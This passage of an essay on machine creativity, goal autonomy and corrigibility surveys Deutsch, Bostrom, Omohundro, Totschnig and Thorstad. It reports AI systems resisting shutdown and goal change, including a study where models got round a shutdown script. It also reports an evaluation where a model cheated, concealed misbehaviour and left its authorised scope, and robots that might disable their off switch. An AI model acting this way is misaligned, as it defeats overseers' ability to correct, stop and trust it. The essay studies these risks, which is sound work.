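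However, Jennings wrote in the 2008 paper that greater creativity lies in which problems people choose to solve, not in how they solve them. If so, the most creative machine would need some freedom over its goals. But his three requirements do not include choosing problems, and a program can meet them while its operator chooses every problem. The remark plausibly explains what makes some artists and scientists great, such as Erdős, but it does not imply that a machine must choose a problem itself to solve it creatively.

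### When autonomy comes first

The computer scientist Włodzisław Duch connected autonomy with creativity in *Autonomy Requires Creativity and Meta-Learning*, a commentary in a collection he co-edited. Meta-learning means learning how to learn. Duch wrote that a single ant is partly autonomous because it explores without direction, but that its behaviour is rigid. In his view, a fully autonomous system has to solve problems nobody foresaw, and even everyday life calls for new sequences of movements, actions and thoughts.

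Duch relies on a psychological theory in which creativity has two stages. The first produces variations, which are "blind" in that the thinker does not know which will work, although habits and past experience make some more likely than others. The second selects the promising ones, and the thinker's values, needs and goals affect the selection. The second stage requires a standard, which helps explain why creativity and standards are so closely connected. But the theory does not require the thinker to have chosen that standard. For example, the robot that laid a plank across a gap kept the idea that got it across, but someone else had told it to cross.

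If Duch is right, every fully autonomous system is creative. Like d'Inverno and Luck's thesis, this is the converse of the claim that creative problem solving implies autonomy, so a creative system may still lack autonomy.

On Duch's thesis, creativity could still be some evidence of autonomy. Suppose 10 machines out of 100 are autonomous and, as the thesis requires, all 10 are creative. If 60 of the other 90 are also creative, 10 of the 70 creative machines are autonomous, so learning that a machine is creative raises the probability that it is autonomous from 10 per cent to about 14. If all 90 are creative, the probability stays at 10 per cent. Creativity is strong evidence only if machines without autonomy are rarely creative, which is roughly what someone arguing from creativity to autonomy needs to show.

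Kristinn Thórisson and Helgi Helgason, whose article Duch was discussing, doubted even his thesis. In their reply in the same collection, they treat creativity as a measure of how powerfully a system learns. They accept that autonomy may require creativity in a weak sense, in which any animal that produces new behaviour is creative, but they do not think it requires truly novel, non-obvious solutions. This seems right, at least for autonomy in the engineering sense. An exploring robot could manage for years without human help by making small, unremarkable adjustments. A weaker sense of creativity also applies to more machines, so being creative in that sense reveals less about whether a machine is autonomous.

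### Why the machine paints

Jennings asks where a machine's standards come from, but not why the machine should care about meeting them. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton begin with that question in *Addressing the “Why?” in Computational Creativity* (2017). Their example is The Painting Fool, a portrait-painting program that Colton developed. They imagine that it can answer any question truthfully. If asked why it painted a portrait in a certain way, it could reply that it had used a newspaper article to simulate a mood. It read the article because its programmer told it to, and the programmer wanted it to have an interesting story behind its work so that it would seem more creative. Every further question leads back to the programmer's purposes.

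If the program had its own preferences, it could explain a colour by saying that it prefers that colour, but it still could not explain why it has that preference. Curiosity does not solve this problem either. In Curious Whispers, a society of small robots listens for tunes that are neither too familiar nor too strange, and a robot that hears nothing interesting makes its own tune. Guckelsberger and colleagues find it unclear what interesting tunes have to do with a robot's survival, so they do not think this goal is the robots' own.

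Guckelsberger and colleagues propose that self-maintenance can end the chain of questions about why a machine creates what it does. On the enactive account of autonomy, events are good or bad for a living thing according to whether they help to keep it going. A machine that sustained itself like this would have to cope with disturbances that nobody had prepared it for. If it preserves itself by responding to a new disturbance, or to an old one in a new way, they call the response adaptively creative. The response is new, and it is valuable to the machine whether or not anyone else likes it. People might fail to recognise such creativity because they judge value from the standpoint of a human body.

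Guckelsberger and colleagues accept that their conditions may be insufficient for intentional agency, and that a wide gap remains between this minimal creativity and the human kind. The gap is a serious objection. A bacterium that escapes a poison has a stake in the result but no view about whether a portrait should be blue. Likewise, a machine that maintained itself might have survival as its own goal while every standard it applied to portraits came from its programmer. Guckelsberger and colleagues hope that consistently adaptive agents will develop more complex forms of creativity, but until someone shows how, self-maintenance explains why a machine would act but not where its taste would come from. Jennings's composer, by contrast, would have its own taste but no stake in the music.

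Like Duch, Guckelsberger and colleagues argue from autonomy to creativity. They conclude that an agent that maintains itself and adapts must be creative in their minimal sense. They require self-maintenance only for intentional creative agency, not for all creativity. In field studies, unbiased observers have judged many systems creative that did not pursue goals of their own, and Guckelsberger and colleagues call these judgments fair because people disagree about what creativity is.

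## Whether a general problem solver can be held to a fixed goal

Jennings's composer could develop its own taste and still write whatever its operator ordered. David Deutsch, the physicist who founded the theory of quantum computation, thinks that only a limited machine could be both creative and obedient like this. He argues that a machine that could think about anything could also think about whether to do as it was told. If he is right, sufficiently general creativity implies goal autonomy.

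### A chess player that can decline to play

Deutsch makes the argument in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), an essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can think as generally as a person. By "thinking" he means any process that can create explanations. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that people create explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses, and he thinks any thinking machine would have to do the same. He thinks updating probabilities is not enough, because it only adjusts or chooses among guesses the thinker already has.

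His argument has five steps:

1. A general thinker has no preset criterion of success, because nobody can specify in advance what a good explanation will look like.
2. Its objectives are ideas like any others, so it creates and revises them as it searches.
3. Nobody knows beforehand which ideas a problem will require, so closing off any of them impairs the search.
4. The ideas that must stay open include doubts about the objective it was given.
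5. Therefore a general thinker must be able to disobey.

Deutsch does not state the fourth step separately, but he needs it to get from an open search to disobedience.

Deutsch's main example is chess. Every position has a finite tree of possible continuations, which is far too large to search completely. He says every improvement in chess programs since Turing designed one in 1948 has come from confining the program's search more narrowly to branches likely to end in checkmate or, failing that, a draw. A general thinker could also learn to win at chess, but it could decide not to play, give up a winning line for a more interesting one, or invent a new game. A chess engine cannot have such ideas, and Deutsch thinks this inability is what makes it good at chess.

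Deutsch concludes that programmers will never get to AGI by defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it. He thinks they could not train it to disobey either. He imagines a school with compulsory lessons in disobedience and an end-of-term exam, all of which a disobedient pupil would presumably skip. In a later interview, Naval's *The Deutsch Files III* (2024), he called programming someone to be disobedient "inherently impossible".

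Deutsch gave his best illustration of the third step in Joseph Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a podcast with the psychologist Steven Pinker. Nobody in 1900 would have predicted that uranium would help supply electricity in 2000, and a machine built then that could not think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power. Pinker accepted that a machine could invent it only if its knowledge was unconstrained, but asked why its goals had to be unconstrained too.

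### Why a clever machine might keep a foolish goal

Pinker was appealing to David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned a similar idea into the orthogonality thesis, which is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. An extremely intelligent machine might, for example, want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. The "almost" allows for exceptions such as a very simple system, which may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, or a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

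Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. This man would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than a slight ache next Wednesday. Parfit considered such a preference irrational, but Bostrom points out that the man could still be brilliant at planning.

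The thesis does not depend on Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate action. Bostrom argues that even if some beliefs can, an agent might have a desire strong enough to override them, or might become very intelligent without ever acquiring them. He adds that the thesis concerns what is possible and does not imply that engineers could easily give a machine whatever goal they liked.

*General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version of the thesis in three steps. First, superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, at least in theory. Second, if people can build a human-level AI, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals. Third, the same is therefore true of any superintelligence people could build, directly or indirectly. Deutsch would reject the second step, since he thinks nobody can build a human-level thinker by specifying what it should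 aim at.

This does not explain why a machine would keep its goal once it could change it. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems will have "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless someone counteracts them. He expected self-improving systems to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome according to how much the system values it. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a page on Omohundro's website, describes a chess robot whose utility function someone wants to change so that it also plays checkers. The robot would resist because the change would lead it to play less chess.

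The robot resists because it judges the change by its current goal. Suppose it values only chess and plays ten games a day, but after the change it would play five games of chess and five of checkers. By its current standard, keeping its goal is worth 10 and changing it is worth 5, so it refuses, even though the altered robot would be just as satisfied with its ten games.

However, an agent may change its goal when doing so serves the goal it already has. If the owner will scrap a refusing robot with probability *p*, refusing is worth only 10(1 − *p*) games on average. Accepting is still worth 5, so the robot should accept whenever *p* is more than one half. Self-Aware Systems mentions machines that accept new goals to avoid being shut down, or for payment when they are very poor. Bostrom adds that an agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal so that others will trust it, or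 delete part of its utility function if storing that part uses more resources than it is worth.

Omohundro's robot and Deutsch's chess player behave so differently because the two arguments start from different assumptions. Omohundro assumes an agent with a definite final goal and shows that it has a reason to keep it. Deutsch denies that a general thinker has such a goal, so the goal-preservation argument cannot refute him. The orthogonality thesis does contradict him. We can easily imagine a brilliant sand-counter, but that is not strong evidence that one could exist. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on Bostrom's later book, notes that Bostrom answers critics by supposing that a machine *could* have overwhelming, stable final goals. Deutsch would ask how Bostrom knows this is possible. But Deutsch said in Naval's interview that nobody can prove anything about AGI without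 a theory of it, and that applies equally to his own view that a general thinker could not have a fixed goal.

### A goal about something that does not exist

Omohundro and Bostrom both treat an agent's final goal as separate from its beliefs about the world. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) thinks this is their mistake. He wants to show that a machine could be autonomous in something like Kant's sense, by choosing its own goal or principle.

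Totschnig first concedes that two familiar objections to goal preservation are inconclusive. One is that people sometimes change their deepest aims, for example by giving up politics for family life. Defenders reply that evolution left people with a jumble of impulses, so they never had a final goal to change. The other objection is that an intelligent agent would surely question an absurd goal. Defenders answer that this may be true of human intelligence but not of intelligence in general.

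Totschnig's own objection is that an agent understands its goal in terms of its picture of the world, so the goal can change when the picture does. In an example he takes from the philosopher Steve Petersen, a machine told to make as many paper clips as possible is about to use all the paper, and everyone who could clip it, as raw material. It is unclear whether the resulting objects would still be paper clips. Petersen suggested that the machine's makers might avoid the question by specifying an alloy, a shape and a size. Totschnig replies that technical terms also depend on theories. For instance, the metre is defined as the distance light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second, so its definition would need rethinking if physicists turned out to be badly wrong about light or time.

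He mentions phlogiston as a term that has already lost its meaning in this way. Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things and breathing animals gave off phlogiston, and that air containing too much of it could not support fire or life. Suppose a mine owner of the period gives a learning machine control of the ventilation and the goal of keeping the phlogiston in the air as low as possible. The machine blows in fresh air and the miners work safely. Then it discovers that phlogiston does not exist, and that fire and breathing use up oxygen instead.

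| How the machine reads its goal | What it does | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| By what the word was supposed to describe | Stops the fans, since the amount of phlogiston is always zero | The miners suffocate |
| By what chemists applied the word to | Fills the mine with pure oxygen, which chemists had called "dephlogisticated air" | One spark could start a terrible fire |
| By what the owner wanted | Keeps blowing in fresh air | The miners work as before |

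Whether the machine has revised its goal or only clarified it depends on why it wanted the phlogiston low. If it wanted this to keep the miners alive, it has corrected a mistake about means, and its final goal is unchanged. If it wanted low phlogiston for its own sake, the discovery leaves it without a usable goal. The old goal did not involve the miners, so blowing in fresh air continues it no better than filling the mine with oxygen.

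One way to tell whether a machine has discovered what its goal meant or revised it is to imagine a second machine with the same goals and the same new knowledge. If the second machine would have to interpret the goal in the same way, both have discovered what it meant. If the two could reasonably disagree, each has added something to the goal, and it seems fair to call that a revision. Totschnig compares the problem to the long dispute over whether to read a constitution as its drafters understood it or as they would have understood it if they had known what we know.

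Defenders of goal preservation can say that the machine's goal is still, in name, to keep phlogiston low. Totschnig answers that nobody can predict how a learning machine will come to understand such words, so reinterpreting them amounts to full autonomy "for all practical purposes". He is convincing about the unpredictability but not about the autonomy, because an unpredictable process need not be self-governing. The machine may choose between readings by a rule that an engineer gave it. For example, the mine owner could have told it to do what he would have wanted whenever a word turned out to be meaningless. He would then have directed its response to the discovery without knowing anything about oxygen.

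Totschnig could point out that "wanted" is also open to interpretation, but a machine need not store its goal in words or concepts. If physicists replaced their theory of heat, thermostats would still work as before. An engineer could likewise tie a ventilation machine's reward to the reading on a gauge. The machine might then learn that the gauge measures something different from what the engineer thought, and still pursue the same reading. This would protect the goal from reinterpretation, though the engineer might come to regret having set it that way.

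Totschnig has a further argument, which he considers incontrovertible. He thinks a general AI would understand what goals are and know that a goal has authority only if some value supports it. It would therefore adopt only goals it found valid. But a machine could understand this without caring about it, much as an anthropologist can master the rules of a religion she does not follow. Also, if the machine gave up its goal because of a higher value, defenders of goal preservation would say the higher value had been its final goal all along.

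Totschnig concludes that the fear of a machine that turns the universe into paper clips is unfounded, and so is the hope of keeping a superhuman machine under control. His argument supports the conclusion about control better than the one about paper clips. If nobody can foresee how a machine will reinterpret its goal, the new goal may be no less dangerous than making paper clips.

### Revising, considering and disobeying

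Deutsch is right that explanations come with no preset test of success, but a thinker can have a fixed goal without a test for it. He said on Walker's podcast that if someone asked him to solve an unsolved problem in physics, he might come back a year later saying that he had solved it, that he hadn't, or that it was insoluble. The person who asked could not have listed the possible answers in advance, but Deutsch would still have spent the year on the problem he was given.

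In the same conversation, Deutsch answered Pinker's question about goals by returning to the example of 1900. He said that a creative machine looking for new ways to generate electricity would have to choose between steam engines, electrochemistry and solar energy, and that to choose it would need values it could change. Otherwise it would eventually reach a dead end. But steam and solar energy are both means of generating electricity, so the machine could abandon one for the other, and change its mind about what makes a line of research promising, without giving up its goal. Bostrom likewise says that an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns, and that it has reason to resist changes only to its final goals.

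Deutsch could reply that a general thinker has many aims, rather than one final goal that the others serve, and can criticise any of them in light of the rest. For example, people who want more electricity may reconsider how much they want when they find that a new dam would flood a valley they love. This seems to me to describe most people better than a single utility function does. If it is also true of general thinkers, the goal-preservation argument does not apply to them, because they have no single goal by which to judge every change.

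Omohundro expects a self-improving machine to sort out such a mixture of aims until it can express them as a utility function. Deutsch expects a thinker to go on revising its aims indefinitely. This is their real disagreement, and neither has shown that every general thinker must develop as he describes. Deutsch has to show that a creative mind could not have a final goal, not just that it could lack one.

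Deutsch's claim that closing off ideas impairs the search does not fill this gap, because being able to consider an idea is different from being moved by it. The designer of a bank vault does her job better if she can think of any method of burglary, but she need not be tempted to rob the bank. Likewise, an artificial chess player might consider losing on purpose, see why it would be funny, and still play to win. It would be open to every idea, as Deutsch requires, and still have a fixed goal.

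One could object that a thinker whose verdict is settled beforehand is not really considering anything, like a judge who decides to convict before hearing the defence. This objection is strong for questions of fact. A machine that could think of uranium but could never be persuaded that it was useful would not have invented nuclear power. The objection applies to final goals only if there is something to discover about them. If there are moral truths, a machine with a fixed goal might be unable to learn from them, and to that extent would not be fully general. Bostrom allows that an agent could be excellent at finding means while lacking whatever else it needs to understand moral facts fully.

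The dispute is therefore partly about the word "general". When Pinker asked why an intelligent machine could not be a contented servant forever, Deutsch replied on Walker's podcast that he "wouldn't call it general". By that definition, a general thinker cannot have a fixed goal of serving people. But a machine that did not meet it might still cure diseases and plan better than any person.

Even if a general thinker must be able to disobey, it may not want to, just as an honest bank clerk is able to steal but doesn't want to. Deutsch accepts this, since he denies that people obey the law mainly because they fear punishment, and he expects AGIs raised in an open society to be mostly decent too. He predicts rebellion mainly from AGIs that people enslave.

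Some of Deutsch's own evidence suggests that a general thinker can be made to serve fixed aims. He holds that prehistoric people had the same creative potential as people today, yet hardly innovated for hundreds of thousands of years. He blames cultures that trained children until they were psychologically unable to depart from tradition. If he is right, general thinkers have lived under fixed aims for most of human history. He can still argue that this made them less creative, because restricting a mind to a single line of thought makes it worse at dealing with unforeseen difficulties.

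That claim is about how much a fixed goal would impair problem solving, and prehistory is poor evidence for it. Deutsch infers the suppression largely from the lack of progress, and the cultures he describes suppressed new methods as well as new aims. A machine that may use any method it can think of to cure malaria is in a very different position from a herdsman's son whose father beats him for building a different kind of gate.

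Domestic animals show that obedience can coexist with independent goals, though not reliably. In *The paradox of autonomy*, Riegler distinguishes robots that choose their own subgoals from robots that develop their own goals, and he thinks people may become unable to instruct the second kind. But he notes that people domesticated horses, which now go where their riders want. He also cites a count that found only 14 of 148 mammal species could be domesticated. The rest failed for reasons such as a tendency to panic or a refusal to breed in captivity, and Riegler warns that robots, which share no ancestry with us, might meet none of the conditions for domestication.

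### Training on an objective, and choosing one

Deutsch wrote in 2019 that researchers who wanted AGI would have to give up training programs to meet testable objectives. Developers kept doing so, and the resulting language models have since proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Deutsch can reply that these models are not general. Still, the method has produced far more creative work than one would expect from his essay, where he attributes every gain in a program's ability to narrowing what it can think about.

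The models are much weaker evidence that a general thinker could have a fixed final goal. A model does not necessarily pursue its training objective as a goal. Similarly, evolution gave people a taste for sugar because it helped their ancestors survive and have children, but people usually eat cake because they like it. The agents on the simulated island invented their own games, even though developers had trained the underlying model on set objectives. So training a model on an objective does not prevent it from choosing goals, contrary to what Deutsch's essay would suggest, but it also does not make the model as single-minded as Omohundro's chess robot.

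Deutsch has not accepted that language models think. He said on Walker's podcast that he did not consider ChatGPT creative, and that even a calculator can produce a number nobody has seen before. In Naval's interview he said that if Mozart were alive, an AI could not synthesise his next great work from his existing ones. These remarks predate the models' recent results in mathematics.

Deutsch's more recent answer depends less on how well machines solve problems. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* reports that on 24 September 2025 he and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, discussed whether language models might soon solve quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling quantum theory with Einstein's theory of gravity. Altman then proposed a test, quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI*. A future model, GPT-8,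 would have to solve the problem and explain how it did so and why it chose to work on it. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him.

David Deutsch says human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. He thinks we know that people are general intelligences from their histories of choosing what matters to them, and that we cannot test for general intelligence the way we test software. On this view, a model that proves a conjecture someone gave it has not shown general intelligence, however good the proof.

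A history like this would need checking, as the excuses of Hooker's housework robot did. If the stated reason for choosing quantum gravity was that nobody had solved it, researchers could run the model again with convincing evidence that somebody had, and see whether it chose something else.

The new answer makes it easier to defend the claim that general thinkers have goal autonomy, because it treats general thinking as mostly choosing motivations. But in the essay, Deutsch tried to derive freedom over goals from what creative thought requires. Under the new answer, that derivation becomes circular, like the argument that includes motives in the definition of creativity.

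## Resourceful pursuit of an assigned goal and the loss of human direction

A machine can escape its operator's control without choosing its own goals. It may resist correction because it is still pursuing the goal that people gave it. Suppose an operator tells a delivery drone to deliver as many parcels as it can by midnight, then tries to recall it at noon because a customer has complained about the noise. The drone will deliver 40 more parcels if it flies on and none if it returns, so ignoring the recall better serves the only goal it has.

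### Why so many goals favour staying switched on

Omohundro (2016) makes the same point in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* with the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess. The robot should try to stop people from turning it off, because it can't play chess when it is off. It needs only a goal and some ability to foresee how being off would affect that goal, not a fear of death.

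In a 2008 talk, published as the transcript *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro predicted that the robot would also copy itself onto other machines and take space, energy and matter, because having more of these makes almost any goal easier to reach. He said that unless its designers were very careful, it would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

Bostrom generalised the argument as the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain instrumental goals, because these would improve their chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. His examples are staying in existence, keeping one's final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. He avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and most people have good instrumental reasons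 to file a tax return without feeling any urge to do so.

Even a modest final goal can create a reason to acquire resources without limit. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paper clips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to recount them repeatedly, because each count makes it slightly more certain of success. It will keep checking indefinitely if doing so has no downside and it has nothing better to do.

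Bostrom also qualifies the thesis. A program that can copy itself has little reason to protect any one copy, and an agent with reliable advisers may not need more intelligence. Raw materials may not be worth collecting for an agent that cannot efficiently turn them into something useful. The thesis predicts agents' aims but not their actions, because a very intelligent agent may think of methods that nobody else has considered.

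An agent that solves problems creatively has the same reason to avoid interruption as a dull one, but it can find more ways to do so. If the owner of the robot at the gap had taken away the plank to keep it from crossing, the robot might have looked for something else to lay across. Omohundro likewise expected self-improving machines to treat barriers as further problems to solve.

### What the argument assumes

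Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that Bostrom's thesis contains two claims. The first is that certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve many different goals, and the second is that agents will therefore pursue them. The second does not follow from the first, because an agent can have several goals. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

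The drone's behaviour depends on its other goals in the same way. If its objective adds one point for each parcel and subtracts 50 for ignoring a recall, flying on is worth 40 − 50 = −10 points and returning is worth 0, so the drone returns. But its designer has to think of the penalty and make it large enough, because with a 30-point penalty the drone would still fly on.

Agents can also differ greatly in how much power they pursue. As Thorstad observes, most people want a salary, few rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. An argument that machines would permanently disempower humanity has to show that they would want power enough to accept that result. The drone's reason to ignore a recall is far too weak to show this.

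Omohundro also assumes that advanced agents will maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. He argues that otherwise an agent can be exploited or can waste its own resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, adopts the assumption but doubts that arguments like this one establish it. Bostrom makes the related point that inconsistent beliefs do an agent little harm if it never meets a bookmaker clever enough to profit from them.

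Some researchers have tried to prove, by counting goals, that most goals favour power. Thorstad examines a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In a simplified case, an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room where it can choose between A and B. If we rank the three outcomes at random, shutting down comes first in a third of the rankings, so entering the room is best in the other two thirds. If the room offers nine outcomes, entering it is best in nine tenths of the rankings, because shutting down still leads to only one outcome.

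Thorstad replies by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and that it can never leave. If Dreamland has 18 states and the room offers two outcomes, the same counting favours Dreamland in nine tenths of the rankings. Perhaps most agents would go there, but then engineers could make dangerous agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. Or perhaps a sophisticated agent would notice that Dreamland's states are much alike and treat them as one. In that case, we cannot learn much about shutdown by counting states either.

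He also objects that an agent acts on the values it has, so we can't tell what this agent will do from the fact that most rearrangements of those values would favour staying switched on. Tarsney would answer that random goals represent our ignorance of an agent's real goals. That defence is reasonable for someone who knows nothing about the agent, but the people who trained it usually know more.

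According to Tarsney, the claim that power is a convergent goal is partly true but may not predict much. We often cannot tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, whether a large budget for one day is better than a small budget for a year depends on the project. The claim is more predictive for agents that could gain almost absolute power, because such power would serve nearly any goal.

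The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, a sceptic, reaches a similar conclusion. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports his argument that randomly chosen desires make certain choices more likely but do not guarantee them. He still finds a bias towards keeping one's desires and towards choices that leave more options open later. According to Thorstad, he adds that disempowering people might close off options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. Tarsney and Gallow therefore both accept some convergence and disagree mainly about whether it extends to power.

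*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues that tested whether language models avoid being shut down. Thirteen models worked through a list of mathematics problems. Partway through, the researchers warned each model that its next request for a problem would run a script to shut it down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the script and answered further problems in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When a prompt told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4.

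Thorstad does not find the initial resistance surprising, because the researchers had told the models to finish a task and gave no sign that a shutdown would do more than interrupt it. This reading explains why a separate team at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them exactly how to shut themselves down. The models seem to have followed one instruction at the expense of another. That is still a loss of human direction, but it is little evidence that they valued their own survival. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), which scores models' answers for signs of convergent goals, similarly warns that such behaviour does not establish that a model has the corresponding goal internally or would behave the same way elsewhere.

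### Meeting the letter of an objective

People can also lose direction of an agent through specification gaming, even if they never try to interrupt it. In specification gaming, an agent satisfies the letter of an objective in a way that defeats its intent. In an early case, which Thorstad takes from a 2020 publication by Krakovna and colleagues, researchers wanted a program to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it according to the height of one part of the red brick. The program learned to raise that part by turning the brick instead of stacking it.

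The researchers had not foreseen this method, so the program showed some independence in its choice of means. But it was still increasing the reward they had chosen. Goal misgeneralisation is a different kind of failure, in which training gives an agent a goal that nobody intended. In Thorstad's example, an agent learned to open chests with keys. When it was put somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

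Thorstad doubts that either failure will grow to catastrophic size, because language models understand what people mean. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a machine is told to cure cancer quickly, so it gives everyone tumours in order to run more trials. When Thorstad gave GPT-4o the same goal and asked whether it would do this, it said it would not and explained why doing so would be wrong. However, a model's answer about what it would do is poor evidence of what it does during a long task, and more recent tests of behaviour are less encouraging.

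In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counted a model as cheating if it improved its results by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallowed. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

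METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Treating cheating attempts as failures gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

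The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, although both come from the same runs. They differ in which methods count as doing the task. An employer who looked only at how often the model's answers were accepted would overestimate how much of the work it could do the way she wanted.

METR also reported that the model concealed misbehaviour and reasoned about how it was being evaluated, so a simple misunderstanding of the rules probably does not explain all of the cheating. Understanding what people want is therefore not enough to make a model do it. This weakens Thorstad's reply about specification gaming in general, but not his claim about catastrophe, since cheating in a software test is very different from disempowering humanity. METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more worrying tendencies,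 such as systematic power-seeking. METR would worry more if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to hide it. METR also noted that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

An agent can game a specification without exceeding its authorised scope. The program with the Lego bricks, for example, used only the movements its makers had allowed. A drone that crosses a closed airfield to deliver a parcel on time does what the customer wanted but exceeds its scope. METR's definition of cheating covers both specification gaming and breaches of scope.

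An agent can also breach its scope by accident. In a progress report the same month, METR (2026) rated incidents by "overreach", meaning how far an agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended scope and boundaries. To establish overreach, investigators need evidence of what the agent knew as well as a record of what people had permitted. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents that left their authorised scope in July seemed to do so mainly to understand how an automated scorer worked. If that is right, the aim was instrumental, and the breach is not evidence that the agents had acquired a final goal of their own.

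### A machine with a reason to defer

The drone ignores a recall because the recall contains no information about how to deliver more parcels. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a machine that aims at whatever a person values but is uncertain what that is. If the person tried to stop this machine, her attempt would be evidence that it was about to do something she did not want.

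In their game, the robot moves first. It can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 0.8 probability of being worth +10 to her and a 0.2 probability of being worth −5. Being switched off is worth 0. A person with perfect judgment allows the action only when it is good for her, while a fallible one makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad.

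| Robot's choice | Result if the action is good | Result if the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −5 | 7 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect judge | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Defer to a fallible judge | 10(1 − *e*) | −5*e* | 8 − 9*e* |

Deferring to a perfect judge is worth 1 point more than acting, because she prevents a loss of 5 one time in five. With a fallible judge, deferring is better only if 8 − 9*e* is more than 7, so *e* must be below 1/9, or about 11 per cent. If she decides by tossing a coin, *e* is one half and deferring is worth only 3.5. Her decision then carries no information about what she wants, so the robot has no reason to defer to her.

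A very capable machine can have as much reason to accept correction as a weak one, if it is equally unsure what the person wants. Suppose the robot becomes so powerful that the same action would be worth +100 or −50. Acting is now worth 70 and deferring is worth 80 − 90*e*, so deferring is still better whenever *e* is below 1/9.

The result changes if the robot becomes better at predicting her preferences. If it is 98 per cent sure that the original action is good, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.8 − 9.9*e*. Deferring is then better only if she errs less than once in 99 decisions. If the robot is certain, it can never gain by deferring. Sometimes we would want a robot not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and think it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch.

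But a robot can also be overconfident. Suppose it is 98 per cent sure when the evidence justifies only 80 per cent, and the person errs once in 20 decisions. The robot will act without deferring to the person and achieve an average value of 7, when deferring would have achieved 7.55. Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then have no idea what people want and be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that unnecessary uncertainty reduced the value a robot could produce, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

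Earlier work on the off-switch game analyzed the effects of human error for a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake and a robot whose beliefs follow a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions typically unrealistic and extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error. In this general case, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

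Neither version explains how to build a machine whose final goal is the person's good. The game assumes such a machine, so it does not show that a drone whose only goal is to deliver parcels would defer. The game also has only one decision, and the person's choice is the robot's only new source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. For example, a drone whose goal was to fulfill its operator's wishes might block her recall signal while it read the customer's complaint.

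## What autonomy means for vehicles

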